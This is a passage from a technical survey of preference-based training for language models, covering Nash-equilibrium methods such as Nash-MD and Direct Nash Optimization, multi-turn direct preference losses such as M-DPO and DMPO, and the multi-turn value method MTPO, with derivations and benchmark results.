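Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a judge prefers a response from π to a response from π′. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the 90% cycle, the equilibrium is an even mixture of A, B and C. Each response wins 90% of the time against one of the others, 10% against the other and 50% against itself, so it wins 50% of the time on average against the mixture.

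*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the equilibrium must be a mixture of responses when no single response is preferred by a majority to each of the others. If there is such a response, the equilibrium without a KL penalty always chooses it. Training toward an equilibrium therefore does not always preserve variety.

It does make the policy less sensitive to small changes in opinion. Suppose the first of the three groups grows to 34% of the population and the other two shrink to 33% each. With balanced data, A now has a slightly higher reward than B and C, so a policy that maximises reward without a penalty always writes A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. The equilibrium moves only to 34% A, 32% B and 34% C. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the equilibrium represents diverse preferences better.

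With a KL penalty, each side pays for its distance from the reference policy, and the payoff becomes

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium.

### Mirror descent and two kinds of convergence

*Mirror descent* replaces the jump to the best response with a limited step of size η:

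$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

This is the same moving-reference update as before, but the reward is now the response's win rate against the current policy, and 1/η replaces β.

The policy may not settle even when each round's step is limited. In the 90% cycle with η = 1, a policy near the even mixture circles it about once every 28 rounds, and its distance from the mixture roughly doubles on each circuit. Chen, He and colleagues prove that the equilibrium of such a cycle is always unstable when the reference moves fully. The policy can also oscillate when the reference is fixed. If the reference is the even mixture, the policy generates all the training responses and each round of IPO reaches its optimum, their results imply that the policy oscillates for β below 0.23 and converges for β above 0.35.

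They also simulated 118 cyclic sets of preferences and found that oscillations generally grew as α rose or β fell. They created these cycles by comparing each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, so the number of cycles is weak evidence of how common they are in practice.

A method can keep cycling and still converge *on average*. In the best-response cycle, each policy loses to the next one 90% of the time. But three rounds produce one policy for each of the three responses, and an even mixture of these policies is the equilibrium. Mirror descent with suitable step sizes converges on average in every preference game. To use the average policy, a developer would have to store the model from every round and pick one at random to answer each prompt. Developers would rather have *last-policy convergence*, where the final model itself approaches the equilibrium.

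### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues achieve last-policy convergence by pulling the policy back towards the reference at each step. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first forms a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, then takes a mirror-descent step from that mixture, with the mixture also serving as the opponent:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta_t P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}$$

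If π\* is the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty, each step satisfies

$$\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta_t\beta)\,\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2$$

The first term shrinks the remaining distance, and the second is the error from taking a step of finite size. A constant step size would leave some error for ever, so the steps have to become smaller. With η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), the result after T rounds is

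$$\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}$$

The bound shrinks at an O(1/T) rate, so doubling the number of rounds roughly halves it. The penalty has a larger effect, since bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes 79 rounds when β = 1 and almost 8,000 when β = 0.1. The bound does not get worse if some responses are very rare under the reference policy, unlike the bound for MTPO, a related method for conversations.

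The theorem assumes that the learner has the exact value of every win rate, carries out each update exactly and can set each response's probability separately. It also applies to the game with the penalty, whose equilibrium can differ from the original game's. In the 90% cycle, an uneven reference policy would move the equilibrium away from the even mixture.

For language models, Munos and colleagues replaced the exact update with a policy gradient and trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They compared 14 models, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. The version of Nash-MD whose opponent was closest to the current policy beat all 13 others. It won 59% of comparisons with a model trained by pure self-play, 84% with a model trained only against the original policy and 60% with a standard RLHF model. The researchers caution against treating the comparison with RLHF as fair, because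 the two methods learned from different kinds of judge and the researchers had not tuned the settings for each method.

### Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) turns the mirror-descent step into a regression like DPO's. In each round, a response's reward is its win rate against the current policy. Training then adjusts the new policy until the implicit rewards of any two responses, measured relative to the current policy, differ by the same amount as their win rates.

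If a round reaches its exact optimum, the new policy beats the old one by a guaranteed margin:

$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement. But in a cycle, every policy can beat the previous one without any overall improvement, and with the basic algorithm, only the average of the policies converges. Rosset and colleagues recommend keeping the policy that does best on validation data across all rounds, and describe an extension in which the last policy converges.

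The practical version is close to iterative DPO with a moving reference. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, GPT-4 adds one, and GPT-4 ranks them all. DPO then trains the policy on pairs of responses that are far apart in the ranking. This procedure raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 7% to 33%. Part of that gain may come from learning to write like GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence for the equilibrium theory.

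### Later Nash methods

Later work tries to reach the equilibrium faster, keep training stable or explore more widely. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses an *optimistic* form of mirror descent. The learner takes a trial step based on the previous win rates, measures how the trial policy performs, and uses that result for the real step. This counteracts the rotation. In the 90% cycle with η = 1, the distance from the even mixture roughly halves on each circuit instead of doubling.

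They prove that the last policy approaches an equilibrium of the original game, without a KL penalty, and that the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step after an initial phase. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability. Language does not satisfy this condition, because most strings of tokens are gibberish that loses to any sensible answer. Their experiments supported the method with neural policies, which the theorem does not cover.

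Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply a Nash method to image generators and keep each new policy close to both the previous policy and the original one. Staying near the previous policy keeps the updates stable, and staying near the original limits how much the new policy exploits errors in the judge. The method outperformed earlier preference methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

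Nan and colleagues show that Nash methods can also fail to explore. They constructed a game in which INPO, a widely used iterative method, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β. At β = 0.01, their theorem implies that INPO has at least a 90% chance of still being far from the equilibrium after a billion samples. At β = 0.1, the bound is too weak to be informative. Their method, ENPO, removes the exponential dependence by training a second policy to find opponents that expose poorly tested parts of the game, and by adding a term that keeps the main policy's recent responses likely. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a practical version of ENPO outperformed the other RLHF and Nash methods they tried, with the same amount of computation.

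### What survives approximation

A neural network cannot set the probability of each response separately, and it is trained on a limited number of comparisons. Rosset and colleagues bound the resulting error for a single round, assuming that the network can represent the exact target. Their bound on the squared distance between the trained policy and the target is proportional to 1/N for N training pairs, multiplied by a factor that is large when the pairs poorly cover the responses that the two policies produce. They expect the errors from separate rounds to add up, but their theorem does not cover multiple rounds.

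Errors in the judge remain even if training is perfect. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, isolate this problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Their method draws a set of responses from the model, asks a preference model to compare every pair, and computes the equilibrium among them. They measure the result by its *duality gap*, which is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds 50%. The gap is 0 at the equilibrium and 0.8 for a policy that always writes A in the 90% cycle. With enough samples, they prove that

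$$\text{gap} \le 3\,\varepsilon\, C$$

where ε is the preference model's typical error on the original policy's responses, and C is 1 divided by the probability of that policy's rarest response. With three equally likely responses and an error of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.45. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from the constant.

A real language model gives some texts almost no probability, which makes C so large that the bound rules out no outcome. The method still worked well in practice, and on summarization it matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

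## Direct preference losses over several turns

When a user or a tool responds between the model's actions, the same action may lead to different states. The intermediate values that cancel in the token-level derivation of DPO may then not cancel.

### What fails to cancel

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what remains when the values do not cancel. They treat each of the model's messages as one action and charge the KL penalty at every turn. An interaction has H turns and earns a single utility u at the end. The Q-value of an earlier action is then an average over the answers that could follow it:

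$$Q(s_h,a_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{h+1})\big]$$

The implicit reward of an action still equals its advantage, Q − V. Adding these advantages over a whole trajectory gives

$$u = \beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)} \;+\; V(s_1) \;+\; \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big[V(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\,V(s_{h+1})\Big]$$

When DPO compares two trajectories for the same prompt, the starting value V(s₁) cancels as before. The last sum measures luck by adding up how much better or worse each answer left the situation than the average answer would have. It is zero for every trajectory only if the history determines each answer or all possible answers are equally good.

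### A risky action and a safe one

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a risky action and a safe one. The risky action yields 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while the safe action always yields 7. The reference policy picks each action half the time, and β is 1.

The Q-values are 6 and 7, so the optimal policy under the KL penalty picks the safe action 73% of the time. The table splits each utility into the three parts of the decomposition.

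| Outcome | Utility | Log-ratio | Starting value | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, succeeds | 10 | −0.62 | 6.62 | +4 |
| Risky, fails | 0 | −0.62 | 6.62 | −6 |
| Safe | 7 | +0.38 | 6.62 | 0 |

Suppose a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model compares risky trajectories with safe ones. The judge prefers the risky trajectory 95% of the time if it succeeded and 0.1% of the time if it failed, which makes 57% overall. DPO must fit this figure with the log-ratios alone, so its policy picks the risky action 57% of the time and the safe one 43%. The optimal policy picks the safe action 73% of the time, but more comparisons only bring DPO's policy closer to 43%. A weaker penalty widens the gap. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy almost always picks the safe action, whereas DPO's policy picks it 5% of the time.

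A large dataset does not remove the luck term, even though the term averages zero for each action, because the logistic function flattens out. A success 4 above expectation nearly guarantees a win, but a failure 6 below expectation still loses only one comparison. Fitting the log-ratios to observed utilities by squared error, as in the paired form of TBRM, would average out the luck in this example. It would not do so in general when further choices follow the answer, because the double-sampling problem returns.

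### Whether this is an error

Xiong and colleagues consider the discrepancy a bias because their goal is the highest expected utility after the penalty. A developer who cares about how often the agent's outcome beats the alternative would instead consider the risky action the better choice, because it wins most comparisons. The Nash methods for repeated training also optimise win rates.

Win rates barely reflect the size of a loss. If the risky action's failures had a utility of −100 instead of 0, the action would still win 57% of comparisons, although its average utility would be −34. This matters for agents that can delete files or send payments. Trajectory-level DPO also doesn't reliably maximise win rates when there are more than two actions, because the rewards it fits depend on which pairs the dataset contains.

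The discrepancy arises partly because people judge the outcome instead of the decision. A judge who knew the odds and rated the decision would compare the risky action's expected utility of 6 with the other's 7, and prefer the risky action 27% of the time. DPO would then learn the optimal policy. Averaging repeated attempts also helps. If a program always picks the higher utility, the risky action wins 60% of single comparisons but only 34% of comparisons between averages over five attempts.

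Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the luck term with a value network and including it in the loss as a margin. They also prove that a different algorithm can approach the optimal policy when the environment's answers are random. This algorithm estimates the utility and the answer probabilities, plans with these estimates, and uses a second policy to explore what remains uncertain. The proof assumes that planning is exact. Their experiments used simpler methods for tools whose answers are predictable.

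### M-DPO and masking

A Python interpreter normally returns the same output for the same code and history, so the luck term is zero. Xiong and colleagues then obtain a loss that they call multi-turn DPO, or M-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{M-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{h}\log\frac{\pi(a_h^w\mid s_h^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h^w\mid s_h^w)} - \beta\sum_{h}\log\frac{\pi(a_h^l\mid s_h^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h^l\mid s_h^l)}\right)\right]$$

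The sums cover only the tokens the model wrote. The model still reads the tool's output as part of the history, but the output's tokens do not count towards the loss. This is called *masking*. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) uses the same rule in its multi-turn version of DPO. M-KTO puts the same masked sum into the KTO loss.

Without masking, DPO treats the whole record as one long response and also trains the model to predict the tool's output. If a rejected trajectory contains a long error message, the loss can fall because the model assigns that message a lower probability, even if it still writes the same faulty code. Xiong and colleagues describe a case of badly constructed code producing long, abnormal output, and they argue that learning from such text can damage the model's reasoning.

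A shorter derivation gives the same formula but hides the condition for using it. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Dividing it by the trajectory's probability under the reference policy cancels the environment's probabilities, whether or not the environment's responses are random. Developers can compute the resulting loss, but the derivation does not show that minimising the loss leads to the best policy.

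Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, take a related approach, starting from the optimal distribution over whole trajectories, including tool answers. This distribution multiplies each trajectory's reference probability by e^(u/β). In the risky–safe example, it gives 92% probability to risky successes, 8% to the safe action and almost none to risky failures. No policy could produce this distribution, because the risky action would have to succeed 99.997% of the time instead of 60%. The problem is smaller in their experiments because the language models inside the tools run at temperature 0, so their answers are nearly deterministic. Results from live web searches could still vary.

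### What M-DPO achieved

Xiong and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, in at most six turns. Each model first learned to imitate worked solutions, then went through three rounds of preference training on separate sets of prompts, with up to 30 attempts per prompt. A program checked the final answers, and each preference pair consisted of a random correct attempt and a random incorrect one. The researchers discarded correct attempts in which the last code run had failed, since the model might have memorised the answer.

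The table gives percent accuracy first on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and then on MATH, which is harder. The imitation column shows accuracy after further training on the model's own correct attempts.

| Model | Start | Imitation | DPO, unmasked | M-DPO | KTO, unmasked | M-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 79.2 / 47.3 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 | 80.6 / 49.0 | 82.1 / 49.5 |
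| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 80.2 / 48.6 | 81.6 / 49.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 81.3 / 46.3 | 81.7 / 46.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 | 85.4 / 52.9 | 86.1 / 54.5 |

Masking added between 1.1 and 2.5 points to DPO and up to 1.6 points to KTO. Sampling error on GSM8K is about one point, so some of the individual differences could be chance, but all 16 comparisons favour masking. The training mostly made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve. With more than 16 attempts per problem, the trained and untrained models solved about the same number of problems.

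The choice of reference policy mattered more than masking. With Gemma-1.1-7B, replacing the reference after each round gave 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH, while keeping it fixed gave 79.9% and 48.0%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that replacing the reference weakens the overall penalty, which suits mathematics because the reward is accurate and variety matters less.

However, the penalty alone is an unlikely explanation. With a β of 0.1, a fixed reference still allows a very large shift towards correct answers. The run with the fixed reference also finished below the 81.5% and 49.1% that the other run reached after one round, when its reference was still the original model. Later rounds with a fixed reference therefore seem to have made the model somewhat worse, which suggests an optimisation problem.

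The collected attempts still needed to be varied. A penalty of β = 0.01 produced the largest gain in the first round, but the model's attempts became too similar, and it finished at 81.7% and 50.1%. A stronger penalty of 0.5 gave 82.8% and 49.7%. In the main runs, a third of the attempts came from the previous round's model. When all came from the current model, MATH accuracy stopped improving in the third round and ended at 49.5%. Taking only 6 attempts per prompt instead of 30 lowered MATH accuracy to 49.2%, partly because the model then produced a correct attempt for fewer of the hard problems.

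Xiong and colleagues also tried adding an imitation term, the usual remedy when preferred responses lose probability. It raised the average log-probability of preferred trajectories to −126, compared with −166 without it at the same point in training, but lowered accuracy by about two points on each test. The term helped only when the model had barely practised using the interpreter before preference training.

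### DMPO: a penalty on visited situations

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, changed the penalty instead. The usual penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state, but their method, DMPO, compares how often the policies visit each state-action pair, with later visits discounted by γ. The idea comes from imitation learning, where a small mistake can take an agent into situations its training data do not cover, where it makes more mistakes. The new penalty is meant to steer the agent back towards familiar situations.

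If d(s,a) is the discounted share of visits to a state–action pair, the solution has the same form as in ordinary DPO:

$$d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

Z is now one constant for the whole problem, whereas under the usual penalty each state has its own Z. The sum of discounted rewards over a trajectory still contains a multiple of log Z that depends on the number of steps. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's total by the sum of its discount factors, so that log Z cancels when two trajectories are compared, even if their lengths differ.

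The probability of reaching a given step depends on all the actions before it, so an early action affects the visit shares of every later step. Collecting these contributions gives a loss like M-DPO's, except that the log-ratio at step t of a T-step trajectory has the weight

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t - \gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T}, \qquad t = 0, 1, \ldots, T-1$$

For three steps and γ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. As γ approaches 0, only the first action counts. As γ approaches 1, the weights approach 1, 0.67 and 0.33, so early actions still count more. The normalisation also works less well when γ is close to 1, because the weights then add up to roughly half the number of steps and long trajectories again dominate the loss. With γ = 0.5, they add up to 1.57 for three steps and only about 2 for 30 steps.

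Shi and colleagues concede that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in general when the environment responds over several turns, and they call DMPO a good approximation. The difficulty is that the formula for d\* can describe visits that no policy could make. If only the last step earns a reward, for example, the formula keeps the first actions in the same proportions as the reference policy but requires more visits to the good states that follow one of those actions. An agent cannot reach those states more often without taking that action more often.

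DMPO does not remove the luck term either. In the risky–safe example, each trajectory has one action with a weight of 1, so the loss is the same as M-DPO's. The resulting policy also picks the safe action 43% of the time.

### Evidence for DMPO

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on the shopping site WebShop, the household tasks of ALFWorld, and ScienceWorld, a text environment with elementary science experiments. They used expert trajectories as the preferred examples and trajectories from an imitation-trained model as the rejected ones. Some rejected trajectories contained repeated actions or meaningless words, and the researchers kept these for a first, *noisy* comparison. The table gives average rewards, out of a maximum of 1.

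| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.474 | 0.540 |
| Llama-2-7B, DMPO | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.433 | 0.550 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.883 |
| Mistral-7B, DMPO | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.888 |

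DMPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, but the largest difference was on familiar ALFWorld tasks with Llama, where it did worse. Each test had between 134 and 241 tasks, too few to establish differences this small. DMPO has an additional setting to tune, γ, for which the researchers tried ten values.

Removing the meaningless trajectories raised the Llama model's scores with DMPO to 0.701 on WebShop and to 0.724 and 0.617 on ScienceWorld. Cleaning the data therefore helped more than replacing DPO had. In this setting, DMPO outscored ETO, a method that explores the environment and trains with trajectory-level DPO, by 0.003 on WebShop and by 0.039 and 0.006 on ScienceWorld.

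The clearest support for the weights comes from an experiment that varied the length of the noisy rejected trajectories. As these grew longer, DPO's performance fell quickly, while DMPO's stayed fairly steady. Small values of γ worked best with noisy data, and larger values worked best with clean data. Both results are consistent with DMPO limiting the influence of late, meaningless actions, which is useful in practice even if the derivation is only approximate.

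A more recent application of DMPO had modest results. In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to work in a computer terminal. The agent attempted each of 602 generated tasks twice, and when one attempt passed more automatic checks than the other, the two became a preference pair. Training on these pairs with DMPO raised the success rate from 4.8% to 6.1% on the benchmark Terminal Bench 2.0 and from 21.5% to 23.0% on Terminal Bench Pro, but lowered it from 14.7% to 14.4% on Terminal Bench 1.0. The starting model's score on version 2.0 varied by about 1.8 points between runs, more than the 1.3-point gain. Peng and colleagues did not compare DMPO with ordinary DPO.

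### Comparing turns or whole trajectories

All these losses can also use pairs of continuations that start in the middle of an interaction. Both continuations share a history, and its value cancels just as the starting value does for whole trajectories. Only answers after the shared history can contribute to the luck term. Two complete conversations with car buyers may differ for reasons unrelated to the seller, such as one buyer being in a hurry, but two continuations of the same conversation have the same buyer. Such pairs also show more precisely which decision mattered, but producing them requires an environment that developers can reset to an earlier point.

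*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of pair on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of database tasks. ETO compares an expert's whole trajectory with a worse one by the agent. In IPR, the agent takes over from the expert at each step and finishes the task, and the loss compares its continuation with the expert's. The paper's own method, HPL, uses both kinds of pair and adds a third, which compares short groups of actions, such as finding an object and picking it up. HPL trains first on short groups with clear differences in quality, then on longer and harder ones. The table gives average scores over the three benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

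| Method | Pairs | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| ETO | Whole trajectories | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| IPR | Continuations from each step | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| HPL, groups of three actions | All three kinds | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| HPL, groups chosen by GPT-4o | All three kinds | 59.4 | 67.3 |

ETO and IPR scored almost the same, so greater precision alone did not improve the results. Gao and colleagues note that developers can run only a few trials from each step, which makes estimates for individual steps noisy. HPL did better even without its ordering of the data, averaging 57.6 and 65.3, and removing the group comparisons lowered its scores the most. But HPL also had more kinds of training data than the other methods, and its best version relied on GPT-4o to divide the trajectories.

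Gao and colleagues also prove that groups of a suitable length have much lower variance than either alternative, with a small additional bias ε. The theorem has little bearing on their experiments. The suitable length depends on the discount factor γ, which they describe as close to 1 for these tasks. With γ = 0.99, β = 0.1, a maximum reward of 1 and ε = 0.1, their formula gives groups of 528 actions, but their fixed-size groups had three.

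Truong and colleagues found a much larger benefit from comparing steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter planner that chooses among five tools, and GPT-4o judged the final answers. For each question, they paired the best and worst of four attempts, then matched steps across the pair that had similar actions, tools and stored information. Their full method, Φ-MPO, also gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly or ranks correctly by only a small margin. The table gives percentage accuracy on two sets of search questions (Bamboogle and 2Wiki), a test for general assistants (GAIA) and competition mathematics (AIME24). Flow-GRPO is a policy-gradient method for the same system.

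| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 60.0 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 61.6 | 61.5 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| With matched steps | 76.0 | 76.0 | 36.2 | 43.3 |
| Φ-MPO | 81.6 | 81.5 | 41.7 | 50.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6 | 77.2 | 33.1 | 40.0 |

The matched steps come from different histories, so their state values do not cancel, and the loss no longer follows from the KL-penalised objective. The loss also treats every step in the better attempt as preferred, including any mistakes. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments. The gains are large, although AIME24 has only 30 problems. It is unclear why comparing steps helped so much here and so little in Gao and colleagues' comparison of ETO with IPR. One difference is that trajectory-level DPO had barely improved Truong and colleagues' planner on the search questions, which left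 more room for a second signal to help.

### When another model answers

The luck term is absent when an agent uses tools with repeatable output, but not when it holds a conversation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* includes a test in which a second language model answers between the agent's turns. Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B negotiated in six settings, such as selling an item or dividing supplies between campers, and the researchers trained one copy over four rounds. They compared a multi-turn version of KTO with their own method, which learns a Q-value for each message and trains the policy on it.

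KTO improved on the untrained agent in all six settings, so a direct loss can still be useful when answers are unpredictable. The Q-value method scored higher than KTO in five of them, including 0.70 against 0.56 when the agents divided books, hats and balls. KTO did better at dividing camping supplies, with 0.54 against 0.45. But KTO was trained only on whether a conversation had ended in agreement, while the Q-values came from the size of the reward and how quickly the agent earned it. A seller who accepted a very low price would count as a full success for KTO, so the Q-value method could have scored higher even if luck had played no part.

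## Learning values from preferences between whole conversations

Direct preference losses cannot be used to distinguish a good decision from a lucky reply, because they contain no estimate of what usually follows an action. A value function provides that estimate and can be learned from preferences alone. A judge compares two finished conversations, and the value function assigns credit for the verdict to the turns that led to it.

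### What a judge of one turn cannot see

Suppose a user asks when the football season starts, and half the people who ask this mean soccer while the other half mean American football. A model can guess the sport and answer, or ask which one the user means. In the usual labelling procedure, a judge sees only the model's next message. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this favours a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question, which has not yet helped the user.

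Their remedy is to label the message after simulating later turns of the conversation. Simulated users, each with a different intended answer, reply to the clarifying question, and the model then answers each of them. The label depends on the share of users who get the answer they wanted. In the football example, asking can satisfy all the users, while guessing satisfies half. Ties go to the direct answer, so that the model does not learn to ask needless questions. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this labelling improved F1, a measure of overlap with the set of correct answers, by 4–5% over standard labels. This result relies on simulated users, and the simulator was given the intended answer.

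Looking one reply ahead is enough to judge a clarifying question, but the benefits of some actions appear much later. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues give the example of a seller whose high opening price looks like a mistake until the bargaining is over (*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, 2024). They therefore compare only complete conversations that began with the same prompt. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), learns a value for each turn from these comparisons.

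### A Q-function that depends on two policies

A preference has no meaning without an opponent, so MTPO's Q-function depends on two policies. One policy, π, continues the conversation, and the other, π′, produces the conversation to compare it with:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h,a_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[P(s_{H+1}\succ \pi') - \beta\sum_{k=h}^{H}\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})[s_k]\;\Big|\;s_h,a_h\Big]$$

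Here s_{H+1} is the finished conversation after H turns, and P(s_{H+1} ≻ π′) is the probability that a judge prefers it to a conversation conducted by π′. The sum is the KL penalty from the current turn onwards. The average is over the other speaker's possible replies, so one lucky reply no longer determines how good an action looks.

The policy π continues from the current state, but π′ starts again from the first turn. Lang and colleagues explain that a good action should lead to conversations that would be preferred to any alternative, including conversations that never pass through this state.

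For example, suppose a teacher has started a lesson badly. Carrying on always produces a fair lesson, while changing the method produces an excellent lesson 40% of the time and a poor one 60% of the time. Compared with lessons that also started badly and carried on, carrying on wins half the time, counting ties as half, and changing the method wins 40% of the time. But lessons that start afresh usually turn out good, which is better than fair. Compared with those good lessons, carrying on never wins, and changing the method still wins 40% of the time. Only the second comparison favors changing the method.

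MTPO is still based on win rate, so it would favour the risky action in the earlier risky–safe example. Lang and colleagues also describe a *multi-turn RLHF* algorithm, which replaces the win rate with a Bradley–Terry reward for the finished conversation. If the rewards are accurate, its Q-values reflect average utility, so it would recover the optimal policy that trajectory-level DPO missed.

### The update and its guarantee

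MTPO applies a mirror-descent step, the limited step used by Nash methods, separately in every state:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{\beta\eta_t}\;\pi_t(a\mid s)^{1-\beta\eta_t}\;e^{\eta_t Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,a)}$$

The policy plays against itself, shifts probability towards messages with high Q-values, and stays close to both its previous version and the reference policy. A variant, MTPO-τ, evaluates and updates a mixture of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does for single responses.

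Local steps are enough because of a lemma that splits the difference between two policies' win rates against the same opponent into contributions from individual turns. The proof of convergence first bounds how far the policy in each state is from the equilibrium. Adding these bounds over the conversation leaves a term for how much better the current policy does against itself than the equilibrium policy would do against it. That term cannot be positive, so it drops out. With step sizes η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), the result is

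$$\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t) \le \frac{32\,H B^2}{\beta^2 (t+1)}, \qquad B \le \max\Big\{4\beta H\log\frac{1}{p_{\min}},\,1\Big\}$$

where π\* is the unique Nash equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty, B bounds the size of the Q-values, and p_min is the smallest nonzero probability that the reference policy gives to any message. MTPO therefore has last-policy convergence.

The bound is very loose for language. When the first term in the maximum is larger, β cancels and the bound grows with the cube of the number of turns. If there are ten turns and the rarest message has a probability of one in a million, the bound takes about a billion rounds to fall to 0.1, and real messages can be far rarer.

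The theorem is also *tabular*, meaning it assumes exact Q-values and a separate set of probabilities for every possible history. A language model meets neither condition. The practical algorithm departs further from the theorem by training a critic and a policy side by side, using a policy gradient, and leaving out the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. The critic gives one value per turn instead of one per token. Lang and colleagues train a preference model beforehand on a fixed dataset. This model compares two finished conversations from the current policy and provides the only feedback apart from the penalty.

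### Education Dialogue and Car Dealer

Lang and colleagues created Education Dialogue to test MTPO without a built-in reward. In it, a teacher explains a topic to a student without knowing whether the student learns best through discussion, through hands-on work, or in some other way. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote the original conversations and judged which of two lessons was better. Smaller T5 models then learned to play the teacher and the student.

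The researchers compared the multi-turn methods with two kinds of single-turn training. In the first, the judge saw two possible messages and estimated their effect on the conversation. In the second, the policy completed the conversation after each message, and the judge compared the results. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each multi-turn method won when another model, Flan-T5 XL, was the judge.

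| Opponent | Multi-turn RLHF | MTPO | MTPO-τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 78.8 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Judged at the turn, RLHF | 60.1 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Judged at the turn, Nash-MD | 67.2 | 71.9 | 75.8 |
| Judged after completion, RLHF | 59.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Judged after completion, Nash-MD | 55.0 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | | 56.7 | 58.8 |

Showing the judge the completed conversation did not help by itself: RLHF trained on those labels won only 48.5% of comparisons with RLHF trained on judgements made at each turn. Lang and colleagues point out that such labels reflect how the old policy would have continued, so they become biased as the policy changes, whereas MTPO's critic keeps learning from new conversations.

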